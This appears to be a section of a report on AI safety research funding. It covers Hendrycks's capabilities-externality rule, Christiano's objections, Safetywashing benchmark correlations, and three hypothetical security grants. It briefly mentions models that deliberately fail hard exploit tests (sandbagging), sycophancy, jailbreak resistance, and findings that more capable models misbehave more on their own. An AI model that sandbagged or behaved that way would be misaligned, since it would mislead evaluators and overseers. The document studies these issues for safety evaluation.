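Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, has argued for a stricter approach. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term *capabilities externality* for an increase in general capability that is a side effect of safety work. They imagine two ways a researcher could improve a model's score on a safety test. The first makes the model safer without making it more capable, and the second makes it both safer and more capable. They consider the second less clearly good, because greater capability can make a model either safer or more dangerous.

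Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve the balance between safety and capability, and they suggest that more cautious researchers avoid advancing capabilities at all, even as a side effect. They reason that many safety scores rise anyway as models improve, so safety researchers should aim for improvements that ordinary progress wouldn't bring.

Researchers can sometimes redesign a project to meet this standard. For example, making a model "truthful" can mean making its beliefs more accurate, making its confidence match how often it is right, or making its statements match its beliefs. Accuracy is a general capability that every lab already wants, so a project can leave it out and work on the other two.

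In an exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks said the goal is a better ratio of safety to capability, but he thinks researchers will achieve it more reliably by aiming for minimal externalities than by estimating the ratio for each project. Similarly, a company may forbid its buyers to accept any gift from a supplier, even though a box of chocolates would rarely affect a contract, because otherwise buyers would judge for themselves whether the gifts they want are harmless.

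He worries about motivated reasoning, since researchers who enjoy building capable models, or whose careers depend on it, can easily persuade themselves that the safety benefits are large. If applicants overstate their benefits threefold, a funder that accepts every project whose claimed benefit exceeds its cost will accept some whose true benefit is only a little more than a third of the cost.

Competition creates similar pressure. A lab may argue that it has to advance capabilities quickly because it is more responsible than its rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any lab could reliably keep a large lead, and think the lab might reduce risk more by spending the same resources on safety.

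Hendrycks also wants a rule that still works when many researchers follow it. A small group of careful people might be able to judge when a capability advance will help safety later, but in a field of thousands, many people would get this wrong. It is also easier to check whether a method has raised a model's general test scores than whether its promised benefits will arrive in five years.

Uncertainty alone wouldn't justify a simple rule. Parfit describes ten miners trapped together by rising water, with an equal chance that they are in shaft A or shaft B. Closing one gate would save all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing a second would do the reverse. Closing a third would save nine either way. The rescuers can work out from the probabilities that they should close the third gate, even though one of the others would certainly have saved all ten. A strict rule is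 more useful when people can't trust their own estimates of the probabilities, which is the situation Hendrycks fears.

Hendrycks accepts that a capability advance might sometimes be justified, particularly if safety research one day became impossible without it. His rule also doesn't cover every way of speeding up AI. For example, companies are more willing to deploy a system that seems safe, so safety work can attract customers and investment without making any model more capable. Hendrycks expects this effect to be much smaller than the effect of working on capabilities directly. He adds that someone who worried about every such effect would have to stop discussing AI risk in public, since public discussion also draws attention to AI.

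### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks following the rule would mean giving up realistic safety work for small delays. Many companies can't use AI because it is unreliable, so research that makes it more reliable in practice will make products more valuable. Stopping models from confidently making false statements has the same effect. Hendrycks replied that a more valuable product isn't necessarily a more capable one. For example, training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures tends to make it less accurate on ordinary ones.

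They also disagree about interpretability. Hendrycks couldn't name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research. Christiano thought its side effects on capabilities were often well above zero, especially when the research revealed something important about how models work.

Christiano's main objection is that the speedup would be small. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capabilities externalities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or less than four days a year. He thinks that even adding 10% more people who were trying to advance capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because they would get in one another's way and because computing power matters so much.

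This estimate partly answers Hendrycks's concern about scale, since it covers a large number of people following no rule. But it is informal and gives only an average, and Hendrycks also worried about exceptions. He thought one safety team's work on InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and drawn billions of dollars into AI. A strict rule might have stopped that work, but it would also have stopped many projects with useful results and small side effects.

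Christiano is closer to Hendrycks on whether safety researchers should build larger models just to study future problems sooner. He is sympathetic to the view that they shouldn't. This would advance capabilities on purpose, so the effect would be larger than a side effect of other safety work, and the researchers could wait until somebody else had built the models. But a researcher who avoids every project that advances capabilities as a side effect may never do some important safety work.

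### Measuring the externality

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves the safety property it targets and how much it changes the model's results on tests of general capability. They give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model has to identify inputs unlike anything it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers generally do this better, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy.

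The comparison is most informative when researchers apply the method to one model and leave everything else unchanged. Even then, it can't rule out a small externality. Suppose a general test has 500 problems and the model solves about half of them. Chance alone can easily change its score by 2 points, which is more than two months of progress if the best scores rise by 10 points a year. The comparison can therefore reveal a major capability advance, but a method that shows no clear gain might still advance capabilities by several weeks if every lab adopted it. The comparison also misses effects outside the model, such as attackers downloading the code or a lab starting a rival project.

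### How closely safety benchmarks track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are just the most capable ones. They combined the scores of 26 chat models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in test scores between models. They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

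The tests of capability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure isn't measuring anything very distinct. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher is safer:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, for research on overseeing advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
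| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. A developer can therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on these benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and warn that researchers seeking grants have a similar incentive to describe capability work as safety work.

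Two benchmarks with the same purpose can differ greatly in how closely they track accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. Researchers could keep using the Brier score if they compared methods only on the same model. But Ren and colleagues expect people to ignore this restriction once a benchmark becomes popular, so they prefer benchmarks whose scoring separates safety from capability.

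The models in the study are now more than two years old, and later work supports some of its conclusions better than others. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that tests of what a model knows track capability more closely than tests of how it tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, supports this, finding a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular ranking of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked highly for ability, but Gemini had one of the worst safety results and Claude did much better than most other highly ranked models.

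Other researchers have found that capability can make safety scores worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and notes early evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. This is partly due to what the benchmarks measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

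The exact correlations are less dependable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the agent acted unsafely. A score that gives equal weight to unsafe and harmless records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. A score based only on the harmless records had a correlation of 0.16, down from 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when they compared 18. Ren and colleagues tested more models than this, but a few of their mid-range correlations could change with a different selection.

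### Why a correlation doesn't measure a speed-up

A high correlation between scores on a safety benchmark and general capabilities usually means that capable models do well on the benchmark. It doesn't show that working on the benchmark directly will advance capabilities. For instance, somebody could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it the answers to the benchmark's 817 questions, and the model would be hardly any more capable in general. Conversely, a team working on a benchmark with a low correlation might invent a training method that labs then use for many other purposes.

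These correlations also depend only on how models rank, so they would be the same if the differences between models were ten times as large. They contain no information about time, whether labs will adopt a method, or when someone else would have found it. To estimate a speed-up, the funder needs a compute-equivalent gain from a test on a single model, an estimate of the lead time, and a separate judgement about what others will do with the work.

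A correlation between a safety property and model capability is more useful for estimating a grant's benefit. If the property improves whenever models become more capable, the labs will probably improve it anyway, and the grant will make less difference. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to choose problems likely to remain in larger models.

### Three $1 million grants

Suppose the foundation is choosing between three $1 million projects. One would use an existing model to patch software at water utilities. Another would build a general-purpose agent for finding and fixing software flaws and publish its code. The third would create a public benchmark of how well models repair exploitable flaws. For each project, the foundation asks whether it is likely to produce a new general technique, what it will release, whether it might change what the labs work on, and how much it will help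 defenders.

| | Patching water utilities | Open agent | Repair benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general technique | Very unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Open release | Patches and instructions | The whole system | Problems and scoring code |
| Redirection of labs | Unlikely | Possible | Possible, and partly the aim |
| Defensive gain | Small but fairly certain | Possibly large, but attackers gain too | Large only if developers use it |
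| Share standard | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ratio standard | Accept if utilities install the patches | Accept only with a careful release | Accept if adoption is likely |
| Minimal-externalities rule | Accept | Reject | Depends on the scoring |

The share standard treats all three alike, because it considers only their budgets.

The water project is the easiest to approve. It could help 50 utilities test and install patches, at $20,000 each. It trains no model, and the market is probably too small to change a lab's plans. It might add slightly to the labs' revenue. If the team spent $100,000 on model fees and a lab put all of it into research, that would equal about one minute of frontier spending. But the project would fail the ratio standard if it only gave utilities model access they could already get through OpenAI's subsidised programme, or produced patches that nobody installed.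 It would still meet the other two standards, because neither depends on the benefit.

The standards differ most clearly on the open agent. An agent that can plan a long repair, use software tools and check its own work needs skills that are useful for almost any programming task. Hendrycks counts planning and carrying out instructions as general capabilities, so a project that set out to improve them would break his rule even if the foundation expected large benefits.

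The agent could meet the ratio standard, depending on how the team releases it. If there is a 1-in-5 chance that publication gives attackers an extra month with such a tool, and they would do $50 million of damage in that month, the expected damage is $10 million. The agent would have to prevent more damage than that before defenders got a similar tool elsewhere. The team could make this more likely to hold by delaying publication until people have patched important programs, and then publishing only the part that writes repairs. This would keep much of the defensive benefit and give attackers less help, but it would advance general capabilities almost as much if labs could still learn the new method from the published part.

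The benchmark wouldn't make any model more capable by itself, so a before-and-after test of the project would find no externality. But developers might train their models to score higher on it. If repairing flaws mostly requires general programming skill, the benchmark would reward the same work as any other coding test. A strict follower of Hendrycks's rule would ask for a different score. It could be the share of flaws a model can repair out of those it can exploit, so that a model couldn't improve its score just by becoming better at both. The scoring would still need safeguards against a model that failed difficult exploits on purpose.

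The ratio standard also requires an estimate of how likely developers are to use the benchmark. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build safety benchmarks, reports that they often didn't know whether or how others were using their work. If nobody uses the repair benchmark, it does little harm or good, and the money is wasted. If the labs do use it, the foundation has to consider the effects of their spending as well as its own. Before making the grant, the foundation could ask developers whether they would report the score.

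Neither the share standard nor Hendrycks's rule accounts for offensive capability. A team could spend $1 million on a public list of unpatched flaws in the machines that control water treatment, with instructions for exploiting each one. The project would pass both tests because its cost would be a tiny share of AI spending and the list would add almost nothing to any model's general capability. It would fail the ratio standard if attackers could use the list before the utilities repaired their machines.
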